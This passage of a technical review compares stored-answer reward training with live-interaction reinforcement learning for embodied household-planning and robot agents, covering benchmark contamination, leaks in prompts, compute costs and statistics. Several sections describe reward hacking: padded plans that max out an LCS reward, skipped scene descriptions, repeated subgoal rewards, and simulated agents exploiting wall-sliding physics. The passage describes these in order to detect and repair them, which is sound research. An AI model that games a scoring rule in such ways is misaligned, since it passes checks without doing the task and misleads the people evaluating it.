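These results also show that the second gap need not prevent improvement, since ORBIT improved on SFT by training only on fixed situations. Named actions such as "find a mug" probably help, because they bring the agent back to a familiar position beside the object. A robot arm that drifts a few centimetres off course has no such help, so recovery is a larger issue for it.

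Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ORBIT's errors accumulate over long sequences of actions and that the Long Horizon subset is still challenging. They propose blocks of varying length and some form of memory as future work. Changing the reward may also help, since RoboGPT-R1 got better Long Horizon results with a reward based on the longest common subsequence.

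## How answers and rewards leak

"Reward leakage" has no settled meaning. A useful broad definition is any way a policy gets reward, or a benchmark score, from information or loopholes that a genuinely new task would not offer. Test tasks can end up in the training data, a prompt can contain most of its own answer, a plan can get the maximum score without completing the task, and a simulator can reward behaviour that would fail in a real room. Stored-answer training and live interaction are prone to different leaks, which makes their scores harder to compare.

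### Test tasks in the training data

Wu and colleagues collected the runs for ORBIT's SFT stage using instructions from all subsets of EB-ALFRED, the benchmark they later used for testing. Each run they kept is in effect a worked solution to a benchmark task. They disclose this and label EB-ALFRED "seen" in their results.

An ablation shows how much ORBIT depends on the SFT stage. The untrained model averaged 2.0% on EB-ALFRED, and reinforcement learning without SFT raised that to only 14.4%, against 72.4% for the full method. On EB-Habitat, which neither stage used, SFT made almost no difference (13.6%, against 14.0% for the untrained model). Some of the 58 points that SFT adds on EB-ALFRED come from teaching the output format and providing plans good enough for GRPO to learn from, rather than from leakage. Because the runs cover only some of the benchmark's tasks, a simple check for leakage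 would be to report success separately for tasks with and without a solution in the SFT data.

The paper gives two accounts of the tasks used for reinforcement learning. In the description of the experiments, training is "exclusively on the EB-ALFRED Base set", while in the appendix, it uses samples built directly from ALFRED and limited to Base-type tasks. The published sample uses ALFRED's action names, which supports the appendix's account. Even so, the gains follow the training data closely.

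| EB-ALFRED subset | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.7% | 86% | 23.3 |
| Complex Instruction | 62% | 82% | 20 |
| Common Sense | 48% | 62% | 14 |
| Visual Appearance | 62% | 72% | 10 |
| Spatial Awareness | 52% | 60% | 8 |

Two of the subsets that Wu and colleagues use as evidence of generalization beyond the Base subset contain Base tasks in different words. In the paper's examples, Base has "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator," Complex Instruction adds a remark about recipes to the same request, and Common Sense refers to a "leafy green vegetable" and a place that keeps it fresh. All three need the same plan. Scores rose by an average of 17 points on the two subsets with rephrased tasks and 9 on Visual Appearance and Spatial Awareness, whose examples are different tasks. With 50 tasks per subset, the gap could be chance, but 9 points is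 the safer estimate of how much ORBIT improved on unfamiliar tasks.

### Why one dataset gave 42% and another 6%

RoboGPT-R1 appears to measure contamination directly. Liu and colleagues built two training sets. The benchmark set has over 4,000 planning samples that Gemini 2.0 Flash produced on EB-ALFRED tasks, plus over 1,000 other samples, such as mathematics problems. The ALFRED set has over 40,000 samples from ALFRED's expert plans. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model in four ways.

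| Training | Average on EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|
| SFT on the benchmark set | 42.0% |
| SFT on the ALFRED set | 6.0% |
| SFT on the benchmark set, then reinforcement learning on the same set | 44.3% |
| SFT on the benchmark set, then reinforcement learning on the ALFRED set | 55.3% |

Liu and colleagues added all the planning samples from the benchmark set to the ALFRED set to prevent forgetting, so the models in the first two rows both trained on solutions to benchmark tasks. One of them still scored 6%. Having seen the test tasks therefore doesn't by itself explain the 36-point gap between them.

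A better explanation is that the two sources use different actions. RoboGPT-R1 reuses data from ORBIT's first version, and ORBIT's published samples illustrate this kind of difference. A plan from ALFRED reads "Goto handtowelholder, Pickup handtowel", while a plan for EB-ALFRED gives a number and a name for each step, such as 64 and "find a Ladle". About nine in ten samples in the ALFRED set come from the source whose actions and task lengths differ from EB-ALFRED's. Even if a model plans well, it will fail in a simulator that accepts only "find" if it has learned to write "Goto".

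The format strongly affects how well large commercial models score. GPT-4.1 completed no EB-ALFRED tasks when its prompt had no worked examples, 46% with one example and 64.7% with ten. The examples presumably taught it the format rather than how to do household tasks such as washing a mug. Format is not the whole problem for small models, because the 3-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues started from reached only 1.3% even with ten examples.

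To isolate the effect of contamination, one would rewrite the ALFRED plans with the benchmark's action names, remove any task that appears in the test, and repeat the SFT run. Chen and colleagues rewrote the plans this way for ERA's exercises, using rules to replace ALFRED's actions with their EB-ALFRED equivalents. Adding those exercises before SFT raised success on held-out subsets from 37% to 47%, so ALFRED's plans can help SFT when the actions match.

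The last two rows of the table are more informative about reinforcement learning, which ran for 80 updates of 512 prompts each. That is about eight passes over the benchmark set but less than one over the ALFRED set. If reinforcement learning worked mainly by memorizing the test tasks, eight passes over their solutions should have helped a great deal, but they added only 2.3 points (about seven of 300 tasks), compared with 13.3 points from the ALFRED set. SFT may already have taught the model most of what it could learn from the benchmark set, but RoboGPT-R1's gain from reinforcement learning still looks less like contamination than its gain from SFT does.

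### Measuring memorisation with held-out subsets

ERA allows a stronger check because Chen and colleagues kept two subsets, Common Sense and Spatial Awareness, out of its training. They trained and tested on the Base, Complex Instruction and Visual Appearance subsets, and according to the appendix, the recorded episodes were collected from EmbodiedBench. Those three subsets have 150 test tasks in total. Unless the team generated more tasks of the same kind, the 913 recorded episodes average about six per test task, and the roughly 750 live episodes add another five.

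A lower score on the held-out subsets could reflect harder tasks rather than memorisation. Scores from models that never trained on the benchmark can help measure the difference in difficulty. The table gives Chen and colleagues' average results for the three training subsets and for the two held-out ones. The last two rows are other live-interaction methods, Zhai and colleagues' method and VAGEN, which Chen and colleagues ran from ERA's SFT model with the same settings.

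| Model | Training subsets | Held-out subsets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training on the benchmark | 59.3% | 53.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no training on the benchmark | 69.3% | 62.0% | 7.3 |
| SFT on recorded actions only | 59.3% | 32.0% | 27.3 |
| ERA after SFT | 62.0% | 47.0% | 15.0 |
| ERA after live training | 68.7% | 60.0% | 8.7 |
| Method of Zhai and colleagues | 65.3% | 30.0% | 35.3 |
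| VAGEN | 66.0% | 33.0% | 33.0 |

Chen and colleagues prompted seven large models without training them. The gap for these models ranges from 4 to 9 points, which is a fair estimate of the difference in difficulty. ERA's final gap falls in that range. The gap for the model trained by SFT on recorded actions is about 20 points larger, so much of its score on the training subsets probably comes from familiarity with those tasks.

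Live interaction can also produce this kind of overfitting. Live training with VAGEN raised a model's score on the training subsets by 4 points but cut its score on held-out tasks from 47% to 33%. ERA was trained on the same tasks and improved on the held-out ones, so training on a small set of tasks does not always cause overfitting. The VAGEN figures come from a competing team's reproduction, and a better-tuned run might have lost less.

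Live training raised ERA's score by 10 points on the Common Sense subset and by 16 on Spatial Awareness. Some Common Sense tasks, such as the lettuce one, may be rephrased versions of tasks in the Base subset. But rephrasing doesn't explain the improvement, because rephrased tasks are less likely in Spatial Awareness, where the score rose more.

### Prompts that contain part of the answer

A stored-answer prompt often includes the expert's earlier actions, which can reveal the next ones. In the mug-and-plate task, the history in ORBIT's fifth sample shows the expert moving the mug, and the correct answer repeats the same four steps with the plate. By the eighth sample, the only sensible action is to put the plate down. A model could earn the full accuracy reward on both samples without looking at the image.

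ORBIT's filter limits the damage because a sample stops affecting training once the model almost always gets it right. The leak still inflates accuracy on stored situations, which may partly explain why that accuracy rose in Lu and colleagues' phone-agent experiments without a matching gain in live use.

The camera image can also leak information about the answer. Wu and colleagues take each image from the expert's position at that step, and ALFRED's expert has every object's location from the start. After the step that locates the mug, the image shows the mug at close range, so a model can learn that the object in front of it is usually the one it needs. This does little harm in EB-ALFRED, where the agent can find objects by name, but a model trained on the expert's images gets no practice at the searching that EB-Habitat requires.

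When Liu and colleagues left worked examples in the prompt during SFT, the model memorised the form of the examples, and its score dropped sharply in tests that used them. They removed all examples from both training and testing, which also shortened the prompts by about a third. They also varied the numbers assigned to actions from task to task, so that the model could not learn a number and ignore the action it stands for. The published samples from ORBIT and ERA show this risk, since in both, 133 means "put down the object in hand" and 18 means "find a DiningTable".

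Multiple choice creates yet another shortcut. Robot-R1's waypoint questions give the gripper's current position, and their three wrong options are random points in the arm's range. Suppose that range is a cube one metre wide, the gripper is near the middle, and the next waypoint is 20 cm away. A random point has about a 3.4% chance of being closer than that, so a model that always picks the option nearest to the gripper is right with probability

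$$(1-0.034)^3 \approx 0.90.$$

At a distance of 40 cm the figure falls to 39%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. Drawing the wrong options from positions at a similar distance would remove this shortcut.

Researchers can detect all of these leaks by removing the image, the history or the instruction, or by renumbering the actions, and then scoring the model again. If a model without the image earns nearly as much reward as one with it, the reward is not training the model to use the image. Leaky exercises can still be useful for training. ERA's fill-in exercises, which include no image and show the model the actions before and after the missing one, improved its planning on held-out tasks. But a high score on such exercises is not evidence that the agent can do the task.

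### Plans that exploit the scoring rule

Liu and colleagues warn that simple matching rewards encourage long plans, because a plan with more actions is more likely to overlap with the reference by chance. Their own reward, the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the reference's length, has a similar weakness because it does not penalize extra actions.

Take the mug and the plate again, and suppose a model writes these six actions twice in a row:

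1. find a mug
2. pick up the mug
3. find a plate
4. pick up the plate
5. find a table
6. put down the object in hand

The resulting twelve-step plan contains the whole eight-step reference in the right order, so its LCS reward is 1. It would also earn 1 if the reference moved the plate first. The plan fails in the kitchen because the agent is already holding the mug when it tries to pick up the plate. It therefore puts the mug on the table, then picks it up again and repeats the mistake. ORBIT's prefix rule gives this plan only 0.08, because the match ends after two steps.

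Dividing by the length of the longer plan would be a simple repair.

| Plan | Completes the task? | LCS divided by reference length | LCS divided by longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| An unnecessary "find a sink", then the reference | Yes | 1 | 0.89 |
| Reference without its last step | No | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| The six actions above, written twice | No | 1 | 0.67 |

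The repaired rule ranks the padded plan last and still ranks the harmless detour just above the failed plan. But a longer detour would rank below the failed plan, so the repaired rule loses some of the tolerance for detours that made LCS attractive.

There is no sign that RoboGPT-R1 learned to pad its plans. Success rose along with the reward, most strongly on long tasks, which would be unlikely if the model had learned to repeat itself. A limit of 3,072 tokens per response and a KL penalty also constrain padding. The reward rose much more than success in the simulator, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the difference isn't evidence of gaming. Plotting the average length of the plans against the length of their references during training would show whether the model learned to pad.

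The prefix rule doesn't penalize steps added after a plan has fully matched the stored answer. The consequences don't show up in EmbodiedBench, because the simulator stops the episode as soon as all goal conditions hold and never executes the extra steps. A robot in a real kitchen might have no such signal to stop, and if its plan continued with "pick up the mug", it would undo its own work. Counting the actions left in the plan after success would show whether a model adds these steps.

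Hand-written rewards in live training have loopholes too, and ERA closes two of them. Its robot-arm agent loses half a point for a poor description of the scene. An agent could avoid that penalty by writing no description, so Chen and colleagues score a missing or unreadable one as entirely wrong. They also give each subgoal reward only once per episode, because an agent could otherwise move the gripper back and forth near an object and collect a point each time.

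Answers given as points or traces are open to similar shortcuts. When Yuan and colleagues compare two traces for Embodied-R1, they first interpolate the one with fewer points until both have the same number. A model could answer with only the start and the end, and the program would fill in a straight line. If the recorded robot lifted a cup slightly to clear a bowl, the straight line would lie close to the recorded path and could score well, although a robot that followed it would hit the bowl. The best protection against such errors is a test that doesn't use the scoring rule. Yuan and colleagues ran one on a physical arm, with five or six attempts at each of eight tasks. The version that follows traces averaged 87.5% success, so the model had evidently learned more than how to satisfy the rule.

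### What the simulator gives away

A simulator stores the exact state of its world, and some of that information reaches the agent. The effect depends on whether the agent gets it only in training or also in testing.

ERA's arm agent learns partly from the simulator's internal data. GPT-4o's descriptions of the scenes were often wrong, so Chen and colleagues generated correct ones from that data and used them in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Adding these descriptions to the recorded episodes raised success from 25.0% to 39.6% on the training subsets and from 7.3% to 22.9% on the held-out ones. Adding GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning then raised it by only 2 to 3 more points. The agent has to write its own descriptions during testing, so the correct ones don't inflate its score directly. But a team training on a physical robot wouldn't have a source of perfect labels and would probably not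 see the same improvement.

The prompts in EB-Manipulation reveal more, because they list the 3D coordinates of every object in testing too. In one of ERA's recorded episodes, the agent must put a star at [35, 15, 17] into a red container at [76, 69, 17], and the prompt gives both positions. The successful commands move the gripper to ten units above the star's coordinates, then to the coordinates themselves, and do the same at the container. The agent still has to work out which of five listed objects is the star, control the grip and order the steps, but it doesn't have to judge any distances from the image. Results on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could locate objects by sight. Adding noise to the coordinates, or leaving them out, would show how much each model depends on them.

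Errors in the simulator's physics can also leak reward. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a real robot and in a Habitat simulation of the same space. Success in the simulator hardly predicted success in reality (correlation 0.18), mainly because simulated agents slid along walls when they hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot could not. After the team adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. Stored-answer training never runs the physics, so a policy cannot discover such a habit through its reward, but the references could contain one if the expert exploited the same flaw.

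The way a program reads commands can also help an agent by accident. In the EB-Habitat episode where ORBIT found the ball by luck, the simulator executed the action number and ignored the name beside it, which did not match. A stricter program would have rejected the command. An easy way to find out whether a policy relies on details that should not matter, such as friction, collision handling or command parsing, is to change them and test the policy again.

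### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

Experiments in mathematics raise a more basic doubt about whether gains from stored-answer rewards come from the answers themselves. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and assigning rewards at random by 21.4. Wrong or random rewards often did nothing for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. The paper's explanation is that training strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in computer code, and that GRPO's limit on the size of updates favours behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards carry no information.

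*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes contamination as an alternative explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem's text, the same model could often write out the rest word for word, but it could not do this for problems published after its release. Training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have seen before, produced consistent improvement only when the rewards were correct.

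These results matter for household planning because ORBIT, RoboGPT-R1 and Embodied-R1 all start from vision-language models in the same Qwen2.5 family, and the first two also go through SFT on benchmark tasks. Reinforcement learning may therefore be bringing out plans the models had already learned, with the stored answers contributing little.

The available ablations count against the extreme version of this idea. A reward for format alone produced no meaningful gain in ORBIT's tests, although it raised the score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points. Damaging a fifth of ORBIT's references removed more than half of its gain, which suggests that the content of the references matters. Liu and colleagues got very different gains when they changed only the accuracy rule.

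Much of the improvement on EB-ALFRED, the familiar benchmark, may still come from further exposure to similar tasks. Extra SFT on the same trajectories gave ORBIT's model nearly two-thirds of the gain that Wu and colleagues got from reinforcement learning. On EB-Habitat, only reinforcement learning helped, which is better evidence that the model learned something new from the reward.

Two control runs would test the idea. One would assign ORBIT's rewards at random, and the other would score each plan against the reference for a different task. Both would need the same SFT model, data and number of updates as the original run, but no simulator during training. Any gain that remained in these runs could not come from the stored answers.

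## What each kind of training costs

The main practical argument for stored answers is that training with them takes less computing. Wu and colleagues report that ORBIT trained in about a quarter of the time of live training. Yet two published live runs used fewer chip-hours (one processor running for one hour) than ORBIT. A simulator increases the computing needed for each sample, but the total also depends on how many samples a team uses, how much text the model writes for each one, and how much of the model the training changes.

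### Where the time in one update goes

A live update starts with resets, in which the simulator loads a scene for each episode. The model and the simulator then take turns, and in the simplest design, training waits until every episode in the batch has ended. If the episodes run side by side, the update takes roughly

$$T_{\text{live}} \approx T_{\text{reset}} + \max_i \sum_t \big(g_{i,t} + s_{i,t}\big) + T_{\text{grad}}.$$

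Here g is the time the model takes to write its response at turn t of episode i, s is the simulator's time for that turn, and the last term is the gradient step, which changes the model's parameters. With stored answers, the time shrinks to

$$T_{\text{stored}} \approx \max_i\, g_i + T_{\text{grad}}.$$

Scoring a plan against a stored answer takes almost no time. To compare two 20-step plans by their longest common subsequence, a program fills in a table of 400 cells.

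| Part of the update | Live interaction | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | One response per turn, in sequence | One response per sampled plan |
| Simulator stepping | Every action | None |
| Resets | Every episode | None |
| Waiting | Until the longest episode ends | Until the longest response ends |
| Gradient step | Yes | Yes |

A live batch can waste much of its capacity waiting for its longest episode. Suppose 50 episodes run side by side, 49 finish after 12 turns, and one runs to the limit of 30. The batch has room for 1,500 turns but uses only 618, or 41%. Stored-answer training also waits for its longest output, but each output is only one response long.

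The two approaches can use similar numbers of responses. ERA, the live method of Chen and colleagues, collects up to 1,500 responses per round on EB-ALFRED, from 50 episodes of up to 30 turns. ORBIT's settings give 1,024 plans per batch, eight for each of 128 prompts. But ORBIT's model can write many of these plans at the same time, while each turn in a live episode can begin only after the previous one has ended.

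A faster simulator removes only part of this delay. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld, where observations are text and the simulator renders no images. Collecting episodes still took about 95% of the total time. A single prompt can require 240 calls to the model, for eight episodes of up to 30 steps each.

### ORBIT's timings

Wu and colleagues report that an update takes about 2 minutes with ORBIT and 12 to 15 minutes with live training. They report that the full reinforcement learning run takes 8 to 10 hours with ORBIT and 36 to 40 hours with the live equivalent.

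These figures are not quite consistent. The final ORBIT model comes from update 450, and 450 updates at 2 minutes each would take 15 hours. To finish in 8 to 10 hours, updates would have to average 64 to 80 seconds. The live figures imply only 144 to 200 updates, which would help explain why live training took only about four times as long overall when each update took six to seven and a half times as long.

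The comparison is also hard to check because Wu and colleagues call the live system only "online RL" and don't specify its hardware. Their results include two live methods, VAGEN and ERA. ERA's published run does not match the timings. In that run, Chen and colleagues used two H200s (Nvidia data-centre chips) for roughly 12 hours and collected only 15 rounds of episodes on EB-ALFRED. Wu and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter version of ERA, whereas Chen and colleagues report a 3-billion-parameter model, so the timed system may have been a separate reproduction.

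An "update" can mean either a round of training or a single gradient step. ERA trained on EB-ALFRED for 15 rounds, but PPO processes each round in batches of 16 turns, so the 15 rounds can contain about 1,400 gradient steps. ORBIT's speed-up per update therefore means little unless we know how much data each live update used. The total training times are easier to interpret, but a fair comparison would still need the same hardware, model size and stopping rule.

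### The same runs in chip-hours

Multiplying the training time by the number of chips gives a rough common measure.

| Run | Model size | Hardware and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, SFT | 7 billion | Four H200s, 1–2 hours | 4–8 |
| ORBIT, stored-answer training | 7 billion | Eight H200s, 8–10 hours | 64–80 |
| Live system timed by Wu and colleagues | Not given | Not given, 36–40 hours | 288–320 if on eight chips |
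| ERA, SFT for EB-ALFRED | 3 billion | Two H200 machines, about 5 hours | 80 if each has eight chips |
| ERA, live training | 3 billion | Two H200s, about 12 hours | About 24 |
| OpenVLA, live PPO | 7 billion | One A100, about 42 hours | About 42 |

The last row comes from the pick-and-place experiments of Liu, Gao and colleagues. The A100 is older and slower than the H200, so their 42 chip-hours represent less computation than 42 hours on an H200. Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether ERA's 12 hours cover one benchmark or both. If each benchmark took 12 hours, the two together would take 48 chip-hours, still fewer than ORBIT took.

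ORBIT sampled far more data than ERA, so these totals do not show that live interaction takes less compute for the same amount of data. If each of ORBIT's 450 updates used one batch of 1,024 plans, the model wrote about 460,000 plans, each taking 0.5 to 0.6 chip-seconds. ERA's live training on EB-ALFRED involved at most 22,500 turns. If the 12 hours cover that benchmark alone, each turn took at least 3.8 chip-seconds. If they also cover the robot-arm benchmark, which adds up to 36,000 turns, the minimum falls to about 1.5. Either way, a live response from ERA's 3-billion-parameter model took at least twice as much chip time as a whole plan from ORBIT's 7-billion-parameter model.

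ERA's total was lower because it stopped after a small number of samples, though each took a lot of compute. It could stop that early partly because SFT had already produced a fairly capable model. SFT may have used more compute than the live training. It ran on two machines for about 5 hours, but the paper doesn't give the number of chips in each. With eight chips per machine, a common configuration, SFT would have taken about 80 chip-hours, compared with 24 for live interaction.

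### Why a robot arm can be cheaper to train live than a planner

A robot-arm policy takes many more steps than a household planner but generates far fewer tokens at each one. OpenVLA encodes each motor command as seven tokens, one per number. An ERA response on EB-ALFRED averages about 160 tokens, including its written reasoning.

Liu, Gao and colleagues report that live training overtook their best SFT model on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 simulator steps. At seven tokens per step, the arm policy had by then generated about 2.8 million tokens. ERA generated up to 3.6 million over its 22,500 turns on EB-ALFRED. But the arm policy also had to process 400,000 images, which offsets part of the computation it saved by generating fewer tokens.

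The ManiSkill simulator can use a graphics processor to run many copies of a scene in parallel, so the model can choose actions for a whole batch of robots at once.

Other savings came from the training method. Liu, Gao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates small added matrices instead of the full model. Their shared policy and value network saved both memory and time, since a separate value network made training 35% slower. They also made only one pass over each batch of episodes. More passes lengthened training almost in proportion without raising the final reward or reducing the number of simulator steps needed to reach it.

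For household planning, interaction in ERA appears much slower, with at most 22,500 turns in 12 hours, or about one turn every two seconds across all 50 parallel environments. Counting both benchmarks in the same 12 hours raises the limit to about 1.4 turns per second. These rates include the time spent writing responses and updating the model, so they do not measure the simulator's speed alone. They also cannot be predicted from AI2-THOR's frame rate alone, because a single action such as "find a mug" can involve many simulator steps. To judge whether a faster simulator would help, a team would have to time generation, stepping, resets and gradient steps separately, but Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report only combined times.

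### Stopping uninformative episodes early

In a sample of 100 ALFWorld groups, Zhai and Wang found 25 in which all eight episodes failed and 14 in which all eight succeeded, so 39% gave GRPO no learning signal. Filtering removes such groups from the update, but only after the system has run the episodes. Some methods instead use a prompt's rewards from earlier passes over the data to predict whether it will be uninformative, but they don't use information from the current episode.

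Zhai and Wang's method looks at the episodes partway through:

1. Run all eight episodes for ten steps.
2. For each pair, count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one action sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer sequence.
3. Average this distance over all pairs.
4. If the average is below 0.12, stop the group and leave it out of the update.

Two ten-action sequences that differ by one replaced action have a distance of 0.1, so the rule stops groups whose episodes are nearly identical. The episodes in such a group have usually settled on one solution or got stuck in the same loop.

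On the 100 recorded groups, the rule would have stopped 21, of which 17 did end with equal rewards. Each stopped group skips 20 of its 30 steps, so the rule would save 14% of all steps (21% × 2/3). Even a perfect prediction at step 10 would save only 26%, because 61 groups had mixed results and needed to continue. In all four groups that the rule stopped by mistake, the agents searched the drawers in the same order and their first ten actions looked alike, but their episodes ended differently.

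In a full run of 60 updates, the method reduced total training time by 10.7%, averaged over four random seeds. Success on 50 held-out tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, or little more than one task, so the time saving is the more convincing result. Zhai and Wang attribute the higher success rate to a stronger learning signal. Episodes with zero advantage make the update smaller because the algorithm still counts them when it averages over the batch. Early stopping cut the share of these episodes from about 40% to 28%, and the measured gradient grew by 16%.

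A 10.7% saving would not close the gap that Wu and colleagues report, because it would reduce 36 to 40 hours to about 32 to 36 hours. The method might also need a different threshold for image-based tasks, where agents that take the same actions can still start from different positions or see different things.

Better scheduling can reduce the time that chips spend waiting. RLinf-VLA, the training system of Zang and colleagues, lets teams divide chips between simulation, action generation and training in different ways, so that these stages can overlap. Part of the agent can also be trained without live interaction. *RoboAgent* (2026) trains its scheduler on an offline dataset to avoid compute-heavy rollouts, and notes that an ordinary GRPO reward in this setting does not account for the long-term consequences of actions. Learned simulators could also replace some of the compute-heavy simulator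 steps.

### What the reference answers cost

ORBIT's 8 to 10 hours don't include the time needed to produce the reference plans. Wu and colleagues got these plans with almost no extra work because ALFRED's planning program had already generated them. A team working with a different robot or a new set of rooms may not have existing plans to use.

ORBIT's SFT stage also depends on a simulator, because its data comes from a larger model's successful runs. Failed attempts use simulator time too but add no data. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which generated the SFT data that Liu, Nie and colleagues used, solves about half of the EB-ALFRED tasks in Wu and colleagues' results. A teacher at that level would fail about half of its attempts. The published training times do not include the time spent collecting this data.

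Using stronger models to write reasoning adds to the cost of training, and live methods often have this cost too. ERA's warm-start data for EB-ALFRED includes about 48,000 exercises with outputs of roughly 400 tokens each, and 8,834 recorded steps with outputs of about 160 tokens each. The total is about 20 million tokens, mostly reasoning written by GPT-4o. That is more than five times the text that ERA's own model could have produced during live training on this benchmark, if its responses stayed the same length.

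Existing plans often need conversion before a program can score them. *EmbodiedBrain* (2025) used about 26,000 samples with GPT-4o-generated plans and about 22,000 samples from ALFRED. A model tagged each step of the GPT-4o plans with an action type from a fixed list, such as "Navigate" or "Manipulate", and the team checked the results for consistency. Without a common format, a reward program could treat two descriptions of the same action as a mismatch.

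Automatic experts can also produce poor data. Liu, Gao and colleagues used a motion planner to generate demonstrations for SFT, but some of its commands barely moved the arm. A model trained on them often got stuck, so the team removed about a third of the actions. They found that SFT stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, or roughly 300,000 recorded actions. A motion planner can generate that many demonstrations in simulation, but collecting them from people would be far more expensive.

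Adding a new action, such as wiping a table, creates further work for both approaches. Existing reference plans don't include the action, so a stored-answer reward would mark it wrong until someone updates them. For live training, the simulator has to model dirt and wiping, and the success check has to detect a clean table. Chen and colleagues also tuned the values of ERA's dense rewards empirically, which probably required training runs beyond the final one.

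Reference plans only have to be produced once and can be reused in later training runs, whereas live training has to run the simulator every time. ORBIT's five runs with different random seeds would take 320 to 400 chip-hours of reinforcement learning in total, at 64 to 80 chip-hours each. If the live system that Wu and colleagues timed also used eight H200s, five runs of it would take 1,440 to 1,600 chip-hours. The saving could be large for a team that already has suitable plans and expects to repeat training many times. But a team that needs only one policy for a new environment could easily spend more on producing the plans than it would save in simulator time.

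## Stored answers against live interaction on household planning

ORBIT's shorter training time would matter little if it produced a worse planner. Wu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in a table of results for ORBIT, ERA and VAGEN, the last two of which train through live interaction. The table reports success rates on five of EmbodiedBench's six subsets, which total 250 tasks in each environment.

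| Model | Training | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, 7 billion parameters | SFT, then stored-answer rewards | 72.4% | 22.4% |
| ERA, 7 billion | SFT, then live interaction | 67.2% | 18.0% |
| WAP, 7 billion | SFT only | 61.2% | 9.6% |
| VAGEN, 3 billion | SFT, then live interaction | 52.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ORBIT's base model | None | 2.0% | 14.0% |

ORBIT scores highest in both environments, although neither of its training stages used EB-Habitat. Wu and colleagues conclude that stored-answer rewards are an efficient alternative to live training. But the models in the table also differ in SFT data, training tasks, learning algorithms and, in one case, size.

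The comparison with VAGEN is the weakest. VAGEN's five subset scores on EB-ALFRED are identical to those Chen and colleagues got when they reproduced VAGEN with a model less than half the size of ORBIT's.

ERA is a better match in size, but Wu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a version larger than the published 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.2%. The rest of this comparison assumes that the larger model was trained the same way.

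### A difference of 13 tasks

ORBIT completed 181 of the 250 EB-ALFRED tasks and ERA completed 168. If we treat these tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.724\times 0.276}{250}+\frac{0.672\times 0.328}{250}}\approx 0.041,$$

or 4.1 points. The gap of 5.2 points is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in five.

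This calculation ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. A paired test would count only the tasks on which one model succeeded and the other failed. If the two models' successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 106 tasks, and a lead of 13 would still not be statistically significant. The lead would reach the usual 5% threshold if their results differed on fewer than 44 tasks. Anyone with the task-by-task results could quickly run this test.

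ORBIT's score hardly varied between training runs with different random seeds, but every run was scored on the same 250 tasks, so this consistency doesn't show how ORBIT would perform on other tasks. The larger ERA model has only one result.

Scores also vary a little when the test is repeated. GPT-4o averages 54.8% in Wu and colleagues' table and 56.8% in Chen and colleagues', and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 65.2% and 66.4%, respectively.

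### Where ORBIT is ahead

| EB-ALFRED subset | ORBIT | ERA, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 86% | 74% |
| Complex Instruction | 82% | 70% |
| Visual Appearance | 72% | 70% |
| Common Sense | 62% | 54% |
| Spatial Awareness | 60% | 68% |

ORBIT's entire lead over ERA comes from the first three subsets. On Common Sense and Spatial Awareness, both models average exactly 61%. ERA was not trained on these two subsets, so they are the better test of its generalization. ORBIT's SFT data came from all the subsets, so it only matched ERA on these two despite having an advantage.

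Familiarity with the test tasks is a less convincing explanation for ORBIT's lead on the other three subsets. Both methods used tasks from these subsets in SFT. ERA then trained on them in the simulator, while ORBIT's reinforcement learning used plans from the original ALFRED dataset.

ORBIT's lead over ERA may come partly from writing whole plans, whereas ERA chooses one action at a time. The version of ORBIT that predicts only the next action leads ERA by just 2.5 points, or about six tasks.

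### How far each method improved its own starting model

A final score reflects both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the gain over the SFT model better measures what reinforcement learning contributed. RoboGPT-R1, the stored-answer method of Liu and colleagues, is a useful third case because it starts from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as ERA. The table gives success rates on EB-ALFRED before and after reinforcement learning, with RoboGPT-R1's averages recalculated without Long Horizon.

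| Method | Reward | All five subsets | Base, Complex Instruction, Visual Appearance | Common Sense, Spatial Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, 7 billion | Stored answers | 57.3 → 72.4 (+15.1) | 62.2 → 80.0 (+17.8) | 50 → 61 (+11) |
| RoboGPT-R1, 3 billion | Stored answers | 45.2 → 56.4 (+11.2) | 48.0 → 58.7 (+10.7) | 41 → 53 (+12) |
| ERA, 3 billion | Live | 56.0 → 65.2 (+9.2) | 62.0 → 68.7 (+6.7) | 47 → 60 (+13) |
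| VAGEN, 3 billion | Live | 56.0 → 52.8 (−3.2) | 62.0 → 66.0 (+4.0) | 47 → 33 (−14) |

ORBIT, RoboGPT-R1 and ERA gained 11, 12 and 13 points, respectively, on the Common Sense and Spatial Awareness subsets. Each gain has a standard error of about 7 points, so the methods could differ by several points, but there is no sign that live interaction added much more than stored answers did. On the other three subsets, the two stored-answer methods gained more.

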